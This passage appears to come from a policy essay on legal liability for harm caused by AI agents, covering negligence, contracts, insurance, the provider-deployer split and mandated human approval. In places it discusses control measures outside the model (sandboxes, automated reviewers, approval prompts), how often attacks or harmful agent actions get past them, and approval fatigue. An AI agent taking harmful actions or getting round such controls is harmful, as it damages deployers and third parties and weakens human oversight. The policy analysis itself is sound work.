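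AB 316 doesn't define ordinary care for someone who runs an agent. Even voluntary technical standards may fill this gap. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) expect courts to use any standard from NIST, the US standards agency, as a benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers to use it when deciding whom to cover. They reviewed more than 80 comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST on agent security. A common view was that a deployer needs at least one fixed control outside the model and shouldn't count on the model to refuse.

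Some of those comments cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Recent models resist attacks far better, but their remaining failures still justify a control outside the model when an agent can do serious damage. If NIST adopts this view, a deployer that removed its sandbox because a new model had excellent test results could struggle to show that it took ordinary care.

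### What contracts and insurance leave with the deployer

American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the contract between provider and deployer is especially important. Contracts for business software commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a deployer that pays $5,000 a year and loses a $400,000 database would bear at least $395,000 of the loss. This matches the second row of the table, where the deployer has good reason to take care but the provider has less. The provider still has its reputation to protect, so it won't stop training models to be safe.

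Documentation for agents advises deployers to keep most of their controls. Anthropic's comments to NIST (2026) recommend sandboxes, credentials limited to the task, monitoring and audit logs, with stricter controls for agents that have broader access. The comments warn that "security architectures that depend on perfect model behavior will eventually fail". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that users can allow, block or require approval for each kind of action. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

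Even when this advice isn't a contractual duty, a deployer that ignored it would give the other side useful evidence in a negligence case. The provider's position is also weaker if it knows that people ignore the advice, as Anthropic's usage records suggest many do. A warning alone therefore seems a poor substitute for a safer default.

Insurers have started both to exclude AI errors and to cover them. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) describes a "wave" of such exclusions, though the organisation works on credentials for AI agents and has an interest in the subject. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI performs worse than it did at the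 insurer's assessment. That cover might not help a deployer whose model performs as well as before but can now cause larger losses because it has been given access to payroll.

Other policies may also have gaps in cover. Anthropic told NIST that the usual definition of a security incident involves someone acting "without lawful authority", whereas an agent can do harm with valid credentials and permissions its user granted. If a cyber insurance policy used a similar definition, a deployer could discover after an accident that it wasn't covered.

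An insurer can reduce moral hazard by leaving the customer to pay part of each loss and by charging more for riskier settings. For example, it could give a discount to companies whose agents can't delete backups, and require them to report any change to that restriction. An insurer that set premiums only by which model a company used would charge less for a safer model, regardless of what the company then let it do. Little public evidence exists yet on how insurers price these settings.

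### Three ways to divide the duties

Putting the duties mainly on providers is practical because there are few of them and each can change the defaults for millions of users. Providers also know how they trained and tested their models, which deployers can't easily check. But a provider often can't see what its customers have built. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link separate requests from an outside company's agent into one session, and it may not see a person checking the work later. If a provider had to pay for every accident, it would be insuring deployers against their own choices, and they would have less reason to restrict an access token or test a backup. The provider might also refuse to serve hospitals or small companies whose controls it couldn't inspect.

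Placing duties mainly on deployers would make the people who choose the permissions and know what is at stake responsible. Anthropic argues that market incentives already broadly favour security, because large customers demand guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. This argument is more convincing for damage to the customer's own systems than for damage to other people. A small company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If its agent leaks records and causes $10 million in harm, but the company has only $200,000, liability gives it little reason to worry about the other $9.8 million. Compulsory insurance would help the victims, but could also bring back moral hazard.

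Providers and deployers should share the duties, and providers should be required to disclose what their safety claims assume about the deployer's controls. Suppose a provider reports that harmful actions got through in 0.2% of test runs, but the tests used an automated reviewer that stopped 89% of harmful actions. A deployer that drops the reviewer should expect a rate of about 1.8%, nine times as high. It can't work this out unless the provider discloses that the tests used a reviewer and how much it caught. The provider should also name the model version and the agent's access, so that the deployer can tell when the claim no longer applies.

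Providers could list so many assumed controls that no customer would meet them all, and then blame the customer for every accident. Courts and regulators could limit this by refusing to let a provider rely on a control that it knows its customers routinely skip. If many customers bypass approvals, the provider should also publish results measured without approvals. Deployers would also have duties, including telling the provider about serious incidents, as the AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

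Disclosure would also need some enforcement, since a deployer in a hurry may not read the details. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

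### Should the law require human approval?

Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and it told NIST that people get used to clicking through prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, but its argument fits the evidence on approval fatigue. If a law required a prompt for every action, people would probably click through many of them without checking much.

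Human oversight could also weaken other safeguards. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people treat it as a "panacea" and think they can stop worrying once someone is checking the AI's work. An approval step can protect a company legally by letting it blame whoever gave the approval, while doing little for anyone else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". An employee who has to approve 300 commands a day shouldn't carry most of the blame for missing a bad one.

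Few of the people who want human checks are asking for a person to approve every step. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system, but not that they approve each action. Its strictest rule applies only to remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Several companies told NIST that human oversight should depend on the stakes. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. Anthropic also accepts that approvals remain an "important backstop" and that a pause may be worthwhile before an agent deletes a production database.

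Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would take much less time than requiring it for every action. In Anthropic's data on customers' agents, about 8 in every 1,000 actions appeared irreversible. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, approving those 8 with detailed prompts would take between four and five minutes, while answering ordinary prompts for all 1,000 would take almost four and a half hours. But it is hard to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file, for example, can be undone only if there is a backup.

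*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* discusses a proposal to move from individual to institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify using an AI system and submit it for democratic review. That makes most sense for public authorities, but companies could do something similar by having someone other than the agent's user approve the agent's access. A regulator could require approval for a short list of serious actions, and let deployers replace that approval with another control that stops at least as many planted errors in tests.
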